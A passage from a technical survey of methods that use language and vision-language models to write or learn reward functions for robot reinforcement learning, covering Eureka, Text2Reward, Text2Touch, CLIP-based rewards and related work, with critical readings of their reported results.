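Each r is a residual, the difference between an actual value and its target, and w is a weight. The function n turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is 0. In the experiments, n squares the residual. For a four-legged robot, one residual is the torso's height minus its target height. The torso is about 0.30 m high when the robot stands on all fours and about 0.65 m when it stands upright. If the target is 0.65 m and the robot is on all fours, the residual is −0.35. With the default weight of 1, this term contributes −0.12 to the reward.

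Two prompts to GPT-4 turn an instruction into these numbers. The first contains a template of plain English statements, such as "the height of the robot's torso should be at … meters", and GPT-4 fills in the numbers and choices that the instruction requires. The second contains the API, one sample answer and a list of rules, and GPT-4 translates the completed template into function calls.

When Yu and colleagues left out the template and asked directly for code, the model often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand to the handle. Similarly, in a sample for "turn on the faucet", the code written without the template rewards only the faucet being open, while the code written from a completed template also rewards bringing the palm to the handle. The template for this robot begins with a sentence about what the palm should move close to, which probably explains why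 the full system is less prone to this omission.

Language to Rewards uses model predictive control instead of training a policy. A planner simulates possible actions a short way ahead, executes the first ones and then plans again. The user sees the result immediately and can correct it. To get a moonwalk, the user first told the robot to stand up, then removed the requirement that its front paws stay at a fixed height, and then asked for the moonwalk. In a fourth instruction, the user had to explain that the robot should walk backwards while its feet swing as if going forwards.

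Yu and colleagues tested the system on nine tasks for the four-legged robot and eight for a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. They generated ten programs per task and ran each one 50 times. The system could solve 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, an earlier method in which the language model calls ready-made movements. These figures are based on the best of several generated programs for each task, so a user who accepts the first program should expect a lower success rate.

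This reliability requires manual work. Each type of robot needs its own template, and the fixed terms cannot express a reward that changes over time. When Ma and colleagues used Language to Rewards as a baseline for reinforcement learning, they had to write templates and reward terms for ten environments, and they modelled the terms on the human-written rewards. The method did about as well as those rewards on simple tasks and much worse on complex ones. For pouring from a kettle into a bucket, the model produced a list of distances to minimize, and the trained agent succeeded 7% of the time. Ma and colleagues developed a competing method, and their result depends heavily on how good their templates were.

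### Writing the terms freely: Text2Reward

In Text2Reward, the language model can write any Python code, including conditionals and calculations over the whole surface of an object. The zero-shot version gives the model the task description and an outline of the environment, and the few-shot version adds one worked example. To choose the example, a program excludes the expert solution to the new task, searches a library of earlier tasks for the most similar description, and puts that task's verified reward code in the prompt.

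The example mainly teaches the model to divide a task into stages. For lifting a cube by 20 cm, the few-shot code gives up to 1 point for reaching the cube, 1 for gripping it, and, only while the robot holds it, up to 1 for its height. Lifting the cube the full 20 cm adds about 0.76 before the success bonus. The zero-shot code sums all its terms from the start, and the same lift adds less than 0.1.

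Including examples in the prompt can also lead the model to write a worse reward. On a task where a robot turns on a faucet, the zero-shot code did better than the few-shot code. The few-shot code rewards turning the handle only once the robot has gripped it. The zero-shot code doesn't require a grip, so the robot can push the handle from one side, which is easier.

Xie and colleagues tested 17 object-handling tasks, ten from the MetaWorld benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2. They compared the generated rewards with the benchmarks' expert-written ones on how often the trained agents succeeded and how quickly they learned. The generated rewards did about as well or better on 13 tasks, and on four of the 17 they were ahead on at least one of the two measures. The comparison slightly disadvantages the generated rewards because the researchers had tuned the learning algorithm for the expert ones.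 Each MetaWorld policy took about half an hour to train and each ManiSkill2 policy between half an hour and ten hours, so testing a reward takes far longer than generating it. On the MetaWorld tasks, GPT-4 usually wrote better rewards than Llama-2 and Code-Llama, the open models the researchers tried in 2023.

Six further tasks had no expert reward. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, flip forward and flip backward, and a four-legged one had to walk, lie down and wave a leg. The robots succeeded in 94% to 100% of the 100 runs on each task. Xie and colleagues judged success by watching videos, so these figures are less objective than figures from a success test written in code.

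Text2Reward also tested an adaptation of Language to Rewards for reinforcement learning, which worked on only two ManiSkill2 tasks. One reason is that it treats each object as a single point, which describes a swivel chair poorly. To see whether conditions matter by themselves, Text2Reward removed every if-else statement from the expert rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms. These simplified rewards matched the zero-shot Text2Reward method on three easy tasks and failed on three harder ones. This is good evidence that long tasks need staged rewards, though the test may exaggerate the effect, since the experts had chosen their weights with the conditions in place.

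### Rounds of human feedback

Once the agent has been trained, a Text2Reward user can watch a video of it and describe what is wrong. The language model is then given the old reward code, the description and a suggestion for improvement, and it writes new code. This helps when the original instruction was ambiguous. For example, "control the Ant to lie down" could mean that the four-legged robot should lie on its belly or on its back, and one sentence of feedback was enough to clarify which.

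Stacking one cube on another shows how feedback changes the code. With the first few-shot reward, the robot placed cube A on cube B but never let go. The feedback was that it should then release the cube, and the new code added 3 points for an open grip once the cube was in place and subtracted 3 for holding on. The robot then succeeded some of the time. The second request was for a "denser reward to complete the task more stably". The model added a term for how far the gripper had opened, a reward for keeping hold of the cube until it was in place, and another for moving the hand towards the target.

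After these two rounds, the success rate had risen from zero to nearly 100%. The same procedure helped less when it started from zero-shot code, so feedback does not fully make up for a poor first draft. Xie and colleagues present the method as suitable for people who know nothing about programming or reinforcement learning, but they gave the feedback themselves, and few laypeople would think to ask for a denser reward.

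### Objects in place of simulator state: OCALM

Many environments supply only images, with no list of variables. *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing each image as a list of objects with a class, position, size and colour, and having the language model write reward code over those objects. It tests this on four Atari games with GPT-4 Turbo. The agent played from the screen images, but the objects for the reward came from the game's memory, so the results show how the method performs without the errors a real object detector would add.

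The model receives a short description of the game and the classes of its objects, excluding the classes that display the score. Over three successive prompts, it writes helper functions that detect relevant events, such as a collision between a chicken and a car, then writes a reward function that uses them, and finally rescales the rewards to between −1 and 1. For comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues also requested a reward function in a single prompt. The table gives the final game scores, averaged over three training runs, for agents trained on each reward.

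| Game | Real game score as reward | Three prompts | Single prompt | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

In Freeway and Pong, agents trained on the generated reward did almost as well as those trained on the real score. In Seaquest, they reached about 60% of the baseline, although Kaufmann and colleagues call the two competitive. The Skiing results can't be used to compare the methods, because even the agent trained on the real score did worse than random play. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe the two prompting methods as equivalent in Pong, but the scores contradict this.

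The three-prompt version performed best in every game, but the reason is unclear. The single-prompt version left out both the rescaling and the helper functions, and each result seems to come from one generated program per game, so a single bug can change which version does better.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen across ten lanes of traffic. The successful reward program gives 1 point for reaching the top, subtracts 1 for a collision, and at every step adds 0.1 times the share of the screen the chicken has climbed. Because this last term rewards the chicken's position rather than its upward movement, a chicken could collect almost 0.1 per step by waiting just short of the top, but the agents still crossed the road.

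The agent learned nothing from the single-prompt program. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a bug that keeps the function from finding the player's chicken, so it always returns 0. The code appears to contain a second error, which, like the first, produces no error message. Vertical position in the game is measured from the top of the screen, so it decreases as the chicken climbs, but the program treats an increase as upward movement. If its variable `dy` is the change in vertical position, as the name suggests, the penalty for moving up is three times the reward for moving down the same distance.

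## Improving reward code by training on it and rewriting it

The Freeway program that always returned 0 ran without an error message, and only a full training run showed that it was useless. Eureka uses such training runs to improve the reward code. A language model writes a batch of reward programs, an agent trains on each, and the model then revises the best program with a record of its training in the prompt. Ma and colleagues developed Eureka in 2023 using an early version of GPT-4. Most later work on searching for reward code uses Eureka as the starting point or the baseline.

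### The search loop

The user supplies a short task description, the part of the simulator's code that lists the variables, and a fitness function F that scores any finished policy. One round of the search then has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs from the same prompt.
2. A separate policy trains on each program that runs, and F scores the policies.
3. The highest-scoring program goes into the next prompt, along with a text summary of how its training went. Ma and colleagues call this summary the reward reflection.

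In the next round, GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions of that program. A search runs for five rounds and returns the best program from any of them. Each round builds on the winner of the previous round, even if an earlier program scored higher. Only that winner and its summary go into the prompt, to keep it short, so GPT-4 doesn't see the other 15 candidates from that round or anything it tried before then.

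A search that begins with a poor idea may never get away from it, so Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task and kept the best result. The budget for one task is

5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 programs = 400 candidates

and every candidate that runs needs its own training run. For the 29 tasks they tested, that makes 11,600 candidates. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The budget is realistic in a fast simulator and out of the question on a physical robot.

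A batch of 16 programs almost always includes at least one that runs, but the ranking within a batch is noisy. Each program is used to train only one policy, and the same reward can produce quite different policies across training runs, so the winner's score depends partly on luck. To account for this in their reported results, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on the final program and averaged the scores.

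### Reward reflection

The fitness score F shows that a reward failed but not why, so every Eureka program has to return the reward's components as well as their total. A script records each component and F at ten points during training, and the summary lists these values with their maximum, mean and minimum.

The prompt also includes advice on reading the numbers. If success stays near zero throughout, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes, the learning algorithm cannot optimize it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it.

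One search was for a reward that makes a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The best program of the second round added two terms, e^v for forward speed v and e^h for torso height h. These are some of the values in its summary:

| Recorded value | 1st point | 3rd point | 5th point | 10th point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 30.09 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Height term | 3.26 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
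| Fitness | −0.05 | 2.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

By the end of training, the speed term was about 60 times as large as the height term, which had barely changed. GPT-4 identified the flat height term, changed the speed term to e^(v/5) and the height term to e^(h/10), and added a penalty for energetic movements. At the same speed and height, the speed term would now be about 2.9 and the height term about 1.1, so posture makes up more of the reward. The best fitness in training rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

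Another example from the same paper is less reassuring. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and the first reward measured only how well the two orientations matched. GPT-4 proposed a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When the rotation speed v is above 5, its code subtracts

e^(−10(v − 5))

from the reward. At a speed of 5.1 this penalty is 0.37, and at a speed of 6 it is 0.00005. The penalty almost disappears as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of what GPT-4's explanation claims. The fitness still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka keeps programs because of their measured fitness, so a mistaken edit can survive if the policy trained on it happens to do well. The explanation that comes with a piece of reward code is therefore poor evidence of what the code does.

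### Results on 29 tasks

Nine of the tasks come from the simulator Isaac Gym and include balancing a pole on a cart, making a quadcopter hover and making a humanoid run. The other 20 come from a benchmark in which two five-fingered robot hands work together, for instance to open a bottle or stack two blocks. The tasks cover ten kinds of robot. Both sets appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorized much about them.

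Ma and colleagues compared the generated rewards with those of the researchers who had designed the tasks. The tasks use different units, so they converted the results to a normalized score:

score = (generated − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Each word stands for the fitness of policies trained on the reward it names, and F itself is the sparse reward. A score of 0 means the generated reward does no better than training on F directly, and 1 means it does as well as the expert's reward. Suppose policies trained on the sparse reward succeed 10% of the time, those trained on the expert's reward 40%, and those trained on the generated reward 55%. The score is then 0.45 / 0.30, or 1.5.

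The paper's main reported result is that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or exceeded the expert reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-hand tasks, which is 24 of 29 in total.

The 52% average improvement depends on Ma and colleagues' decision to limit each task's normalized score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The score becomes very large when the expert reward is hardly better than the sparse one, and one generated reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Over 29 tasks, a task with that score adds 7 percentage points to the average improvement with the limit and would add 38 without it. Limiting the scores is sensible, but the lower limit counts any result worse than the sparse reward as 0. A safer summary than the percentage is that the generated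 rewards were usually at least as good as the expert rewards, and sometimes far better.

The comparison between generated and expert rewards is biased in both directions. The learning algorithm kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for the expert rewards, which puts the generated ones at a disadvantage. But the generated reward is the best of up to 400 candidates, and it was chosen using the same measure that appears in the results. The experts probably tried several versions too, but nobody recorded how many.

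Ma and colleagues also ran a humanoid task in a second simulator, MuJoCo. The humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 with the generated reward and 5.92 with the official one. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, Eureka did worse overall but still matched or beat the experts on most Isaac Gym tasks.

### What revision and reflection contribute

An alternative to revising a program is to sample more first drafts and pick the best. Ma and colleagues tested this with 32 first drafts, the number of programs in two rounds of Eureka. Two rounds with revision gave better rewards on both sets of tasks. They conclude that the evolutionary search is "indispensable for its final performance", but the test doesn't fully support this because it covers only two of the five rounds. Comparing 80 first drafts with a full search would have tested the claim directly.

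They also removed the component values from the feedback, leaving only the fitness scores. The average normalized score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on robots that have many joints and sensors, probably because their rewards have more terms that can go wrong. This figure is an average over independent searches, while the main results use the best search for each task. The loss could be smaller for a user who runs five searches and keeps the best.

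### Spinning a pen

In Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen. Ma and colleagues treated a spin as a fixed sequence of target orientations. When the pen reaches one target, the next becomes active, and one complete pass through the sequence is a cycle.

To teach pen spinning, Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and a policy learned that skill. The same policy then continued training on the same reward, with the target orientations in the order of the spin, and learned to complete many cycles in a row. Neither a policy trained on the spin from scratch nor the policy trained only on random orientations could complete a single cycle.

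People chose this two-stage curriculum and the sequence of targets, and the experiment had no expert reward for comparison. It shows that a generated reward can be good enough for a very difficult skill, but the training plan was as necessary as the reward.

### Someone still has to define success

Eureka ranks its candidates with F, so a person must have written code that measures success before the search begins. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) calls this the method's key limitation. Ma and colleagues list the same limitation and give "running in a stable gait" as an example of behaviour that is hard to specify mathematically.

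How much this matters depends on the task. A success test for opening a drawer takes one line of code comparing the drawer's position with a threshold. Writing that line is far easier than writing a shaped reward, so Eureka still saves most of the work. For a humanoid that should run naturally, the available measure is distance covered, and a search that maximizes distance does not favor a natural gait.

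A task's description and its fitness function can also disagree. In the two-hand benchmark, the official description of DoorOpenInward is about closing an open door, but the fitness function counts a success when the door-handle distance is above 0.5, which apparently means the door is open. GPT-4 writes rewards to match the description, and the search then uses the fitness function to choose among them.

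#### Feedback from a person

Ma and colleagues themselves address this by replacing the automatic summary with comments from a person who watches the trained agent. They tried it on the running humanoid, with one reward program per round instead of 16. After the first round, the person commented that the humanoid moved in forward squat jumps. The next reward produced a duck walk with alternating legs and a very low torso, and the one after that made the humanoid hop on one foot. The fourth program dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask for it to be restored.

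Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with these comments and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower.

The person didn't need a formula for a good gait, but had to judge the result after every training run. Nobody would watch 400 videos for one task, so the search has to be much smaller. The study also covers only one task and one pair of videos. The other humanoid in the comparison came from a search for speed alone, so it is not surprising that viewers preferred the steadier runner.

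#### Measures written by the model

LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, has a language model write the fitness function as well as the reward. The user describes the system and the goal in words. One model proposes a way to measure performance, and another turns the proposal into two programs, one that computes the measure from recorded episodes and one that ranks the candidates by it. LEARN-Opt repeats this to build three evaluators, each with its own measure, and selects the best candidate by a vote among them. The reward search is similar to Eureka's, with batches of eight programs.

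The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and a later release of Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Only Eureka received a hand-written fitness function. The table shows how well policies performed when trained on the final rewards with new random seeds. The scores for both methods come from the same hand-written measures.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run |
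|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Four-legged "ant": forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

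LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, even though LEARN-Opt has no fitness function. But each method's average run was worse than the simulator's original reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and take the best result.

That advice brings back the original problem, because the researchers used their hand-written measures to identify the best of ten runs. A user without such a measure cannot pick out the best run this way and should expect results closer to the average columns. When the researchers gave LEARN-Opt the hand-written measures during the search, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the quadcopter's average distance fell from 0.75 to 0.46, though results on the pole task got slightly worse.

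The descriptions also contain much of what a fitness function would contain. The one for the cart and pole defines keeping the pole upright as a pole angle of zero, which is the hand-written measure in words. LEARN-Opt therefore removes the need to code a definition of success, but a person still has to state one. All five goals are easy to measure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could write a good measure for a harder goal, such as a natural gait.

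These results also show that a search's best score can depend heavily on luck. In the cabinet task, LEARN-Opt's best score was 0.82 with the random seed used during the search and 0.52 with new seeds. A user who needs only one working policy can keep the high-scoring one from the search, but anyone who plans to train on the reward function again should first test it with new seeds.

*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to compare the user's description with the expert's success code and rewrite them so that they agree. If a task has no success code, the model writes it, using the description and success code of another task in the same simulator as a guide. This needs a hand-written example, but one example can serve several tasks.

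### Cheaper and wider searches

Eureka uses most of its compute to train policies on rewards that turn out to be bad. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) reduce this training with ProgressCounts, a method that requires the language model to write only a rough measure of progress for each stage of a task. For swinging a cup, one number could measure how close the hands are to the handles and another how far the cup has turned. The model doesn't have to choose weights or scales, which usually take trial and error to set.

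A fixed procedure divides the progress values into about 1,000 bins and counts how often the agent has visited each one. The agent's reward is then

reward = success reward + λ / √c

where c is the number of visits to the current bin and λ is a small constant, 0.001 in the main experiments. The bonus is 0.001 on the first visit to a bin, 0.0001 on the hundredth and 0.00001 on the ten-thousandth. The agent therefore earns most by reaching stages of the task that it has rarely seen. Because the bonus fades, an error in the progress function should do less lasting damage than an error in a shaped reward, which the agent can go on collecting forever.

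Sarukkai and colleagues tested ProgressCounts with GPT-4 Turbo on the 20 two-hand tasks. They trained on four progress functions per task and kept the best. The average success rate was 0.59, about 4% above Eureka's, with a twentieth of the 80 candidates Eureka used in a single search, not counting restarts. Eureka needed 48 candidates to match the expert rewards.

The lead in success rate is small, and ProgressCounts matched or beat Eureka on only 13 of the 20 tasks. The saving in training runs matters more, and it also allows much longer training for each candidate. On a task where each hand throws an object to the other, ProgressCounts and all the baselines had success rates near zero at the normal training length. With 20 times as much training for each of its four candidates, ProgressCounts produced a policy that succeeded 55% of the time.

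Both the counting and the progress bins seem to matter. When Sarukkai and colleagues dropped the counting and used the sum of the progress values as an ordinary shaped reward, the average success rate fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they kept the counting but replaced the progress bins with a generic way of grouping similar states, it fell to 0.34. The two lower figures come from one training run per task, while the 0.59 is an average over five.

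ProgressCounts requires a little more human work than Eureka, because someone has to write a small library of helper functions for each family of tasks. The library for the two-hand tasks has three functions that measure distances and differences in rotation. Without the library, success at catching an object underarm fell from 0.76 to zero, because the model included the object's speed in its measure of progress. Success at swinging a cup fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. ProgressCounts also uses the success reward in training, so it depends on a coded definition of success at least as much as Eureka does.

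Heng and colleagues address Eureka's short memory instead. Their system keeps a table that records, for every variable in the simulator, how many reward programs have used it and how successful those programs were. If a program with four variables reaches a success rate of 0.6, each variable gets a credit of 0.15. The prompt includes this table and encourages the language model to try variables with high credit and little use. Because the table has one row per variable, it stays the same length however many programs the search has tried.

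The search also separates two decisions that Eureka makes together. In odd-numbered rounds, the model chooses which variables to use. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps them and changes the calculations if the previous round's best program passed a success threshold. If that program fell below the threshold, the model sees only its first and last lines, so that it does not copy a mediocre design.

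Dividing the credit equally is crude because a useless variable in a successful program gets as much credit as the one that made it work. With enough programs, useful variables should still end up with more credit. Heng and colleagues report better and more stable rewards than Eureka, using the same GPT-4 version, the same 20 tasks and the same five rounds of 16 programs. Their threshold is the average success rate of 16 independent first drafts, which requires extra training.

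Another option is to train less on weak candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls describe ORSO, a 2024 method for choosing a reward function that balances exploring new candidates against concentrating on promising ones. It still compares the candidates using a measure defined in advance.

### Text2Touch: rewards for a hand with a sense of touch

Ma and colleagues evaluated Eureka only in simulation, apart from a preliminary test of hopping. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a real four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand has to keep an object off its palm and rotate it about any of three axes, with the palm facing up or down. When the palm faces down, the object falls if the grip is poor.

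The simulator for this task has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in the original Eureka examples, and Eureka's prompt did not work. Field and colleagues changed the prompt to list every variable and its type in an example of the function's first line, because the models had been getting names and types wrong. The new prompt also let the model set the sizes of the success bonus and the penalty for ending an episode early.

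The second change addresses the scale of the success bonus. Eureka adds a fixed one to whatever reward the model writes. If the generated terms add up to thousands over an episode, a bonus of 10 has almost no effect, and if they add up to 1, the same bonus far outweighs them. In Text2Touch, the bonus and the penalty are variables that the model can multiply and combine with its other terms. The prompt does not include the conditions that trigger them.

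Field and colleagues tested five language models with each combination of the two changes, for a total of 2,000 reward functions. The table gives the best number of full rotations per episode in simulation after full training. The human-written reward reached 4.92.

| Model | Eureka's prompt | Variable list only | Adjustable bonus only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.46 |
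| o3-mini | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.42 | 5.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.26 | 5.08 |

Every model needed the adjustable bonus, and three of the five also needed the list of variables. With the right prompt, the choice of model had little effect on the best result but more on reliability. In the experiments that produced each model's best reward, between 45% and 93% of the programs ran, depending on the model. Each batch had only four programs, so at 45% about one batch in 11 would contain none that ran.

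Field and colleagues could train on so many reward programs because they used short test runs. Full training takes 8 billion simulation steps, but they tested each program for only 150 million. A search of five rounds with four programs each therefore took 3 billion steps, less than half as many as one full run. The risk is that short runs can lead researchers to reject a program that produces slow progress at first but would have done well later.

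The generated rewards were also simpler. The best ones used 5 to 12 variables and 24 to 43 lines of code, while the human-written reward used 66 variables and 111 lines. The generated rewards made the hand turn the object faster, but in simulation it did not hold on for as long. Episodes lasted about 23 to 24 seconds on average with the best generated rewards and 27 seconds with the human-written one, out of a possible 30. The fitness function counts completed steps of rotation, so the search was more likely to select for speed than for a secure grip.

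The generated reward is used only in simulation, to train a teacher policy that has access to information such as the object's exact position. A student policy learns to imitate the teacher's actions using only the joint positions and touch sensors, then controls the real hand without further tuning. Field and colleagues kept the student's training and deployment unchanged from AnyRotate, the earlier system with the human-written reward, so that the reward would be the main difference between the two systems.

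The tests on the physical hand used ten household objects, rotated about all three axes with the palm up and down. The policies trained on generated rewards rotated the objects faster and held them more stably than the AnyRotate baseline, although they had been less stable than the baseline in simulation. This is good evidence that generated reward code can lead to a useful skill on a physical robot, at least when the simulator is accurate and there is already a proven method for transferring policies to the robot.

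People still did much of the design. Field and colleagues defined the fitness function and used a curriculum in which the target advances slightly each time the hand reaches it. They also tried several task descriptions before settling on one, because simpler versions were too vague and very detailed ones steered the model towards the researchers' own ideas.

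## Rewards from images: direct scores and comparisons

Reward code can use only the variables a simulator provides, and for some objects those variables are awkward to work with. The simulator SoftGym, for example, represents a cloth as a grid of 40 by 40 particles, each with its own position. To reward a neat diagonal fold, a program has to pick out the relevant particles and specify where each should end up, and a different fold needs different particles. But a person can tell from a photograph whether a cloth is folded, and a VLM often can too.

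A model can either score each image directly or compare images in pairs. With the VLMs of 2023 and 2024, comparing usually worked better.

### Matching images to a sentence with CLIP

The simplest image scorer is CLIP, a 2021 model made of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Training on a large collection of captioned images moved the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of other pairs farther apart.

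Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the similarity between the two vectors as the reward. If t is the vector of the task description and v is the vector of the camera image,

reward = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so only their directions matter. Suppose each vector had two numbers, and the description's vector were (3, 4). An image with the vector (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and one with (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.6. The description's vector stays the same throughout training, so each new image needs only one pass through the image network. Four graphics cards were enough to score the agent's images during training, with no calls to a paid service.

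The main test used a simulated humanoid and one-sentence prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The agent learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips successfully 64% of the time, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg nearly impossible, and that CLIP cannot distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing.

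No reward function exists for most of these poses, so one of the researchers judged the results by eye. For each pose, they took the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs and watched 100 episodes. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure is basic and possibly biased, although some poses, such as the lotus position, are easy to recognize.

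The simulator's appearance strongly affected the results. With the original graphics, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. On a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, the agent learned nothing until the researchers added realistic textures. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures, few of which look like a bare line drawing of a hill.

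Model size mattered even more. Of four CLIP models, only the largest could teach the humanoid to kneel, with a success rate of 100% against 0% for the other three. Rocamonde and colleagues also compared each model's rewards directly with human labels of kneeling and non-kneeling images, using the distance

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the rewards and the labels. D is 0 for perfect agreement and 0.71 for no correlation. It fell smoothly as the models grew, with nothing to mark the point at which training would start to work. A check like this can rank scorers cheaply, but it cannot predict which of them will train a working agent.

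#### Correcting for the background

Much of an image has nothing to do with the task, and it affects the cosine anyway. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tried adding a baseline prompt that describes the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot". Scale all vectors to length 1, and let g be the vector of the goal description, b that of the baseline and v that of the image. Let p be the point closest to v on the straight line through b and g. The corrected reward is

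R = 1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)v − g‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine. At α = 1 only the image's position along the line from "neutral" to "goal" counts.

For example, let g be (1, 0, 0) and b be (0, 1, 0). Image A has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the last component represents something neither sentence describes, perhaps the floor. Image B has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), so it strongly resembles the neutral pose. Both have a cosine of 0.6 with the goal. With the full correction, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.64.

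For kneeling, the correction brought the rewards closer to the human labels, especially with the smaller models. The kneeling agent already succeeded every time without the correction, so the experiment could not show whether it improves training. The success rates for the eight poses also come from the uncorrected reward.

### Progress percentages from shuffled frames

CLIP outputs only a similarity, but a VLM that produces text can estimate how much of a task is complete. The obvious prompt, which shows the model one image and asks for a percentage, works badly. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on videos of successful robot demonstrations, where progress should rise from start to finish. It measured the rank correlation between the model's estimates and the true order of the frames. For five frames with estimates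 of 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100, the correlation is 0.9, because two neighbours are in the wrong order. When the model saw one frame at a time, the average correlation on one large dataset was −0.08, no better than random numbers.

Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), puts the whole video in one prompt:

1. A program takes 30 frames from the video and shuffles them.
2. The prompt describes the task and shows the original first frame as a reference point.
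3. The VLM gives each shuffled frame a completion percentage from 0 to 100, with its earlier answers in view.
4. The program puts the percentages back in the original order.

On the same dataset, the average correlation rose to 0.74. The shuffling is necessary because a VLM given the frames in order tends to output steadily rising numbers, even for a failed attempt. The first frame has to be marked because many videos would look just as plausible backwards.

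Examples in the prompt help with harder tasks. Ma, Hejna and colleagues collected 500 videos of a two-armed robot doing 250 household jobs, such as folding a dress or taking gears off a board. Without examples, the median correlation was 0.12. Adding one example video of the same task, with its frames shuffled and labelled with the correct percentages, raised it to 0.37. On 13 of the tasks, accuracy kept improving as they added examples, up to the maximum of five they tried. A video of a person doing the job also helped, so a designer may not need a robot demonstration.

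GVL can also detect failures, since the percentages for a failed attempt rarely rise steadily. In six simulated tasks, labelling an episode a success when its correlation exceeded 0.5 was correct 71% of the time, and 75% with one example. When asked directly whether the robot had succeeded, the same VLM was correct 62% of the time. The paper reports a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.73 for this direct question, but the two figures seem to be swapped. Because about half of the episodes were successes, the published figures would mean that the VLM labelled more episodes successful than there were episodes. If they are swapped, the VLM's main error was labelling successes as failures.

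Ma, Hejna and colleagues did not use the percentages as a reward for trial-and-error learning. They used them to weight recorded demonstrations, so that a robot imitates the most productive moments more closely. If progress goes from v to v′ in one step, that step gets the weight

exp(τ(v′ − v))

where τ is a constant. The difference v′ − v has the same form as a potential-based shaping bonus with γ = 1. On a real robot, this improved four of seven tasks, left one unchanged and made two worse, with ten trials per task. Opening a drawer fell from six successes to four, and removing gears from seven to fewer than five. These two tasks also had the lowest correlations, because the overhead camera did not show enough detail. The average gain over all seven tasks was under half a success in ten trials.

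The correlation measure depends on a task having one natural order. Stirring or wiping looks much the same at every stage, so a low correlation on these tasks is weak evidence of how well the robot is doing.

### Learning a reward from comparisons: RL-VLM-F

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the VLM only to compare images, rather than score them. Motif, an earlier method, similarly had a language model compare text descriptions of situations in the game NetHack.

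Training starts with a random policy and a random reward model and repeats this cycle:

1. The agent acts in the simulator for a few thousand steps and learns from the current reward model. A program stores its experience and a camera image of each step.
2. The program draws random pairs of images from everything stored so far.
3. For each pair, a first prompt asks the VLM to describe both images and any difference between them in terms of the goal.
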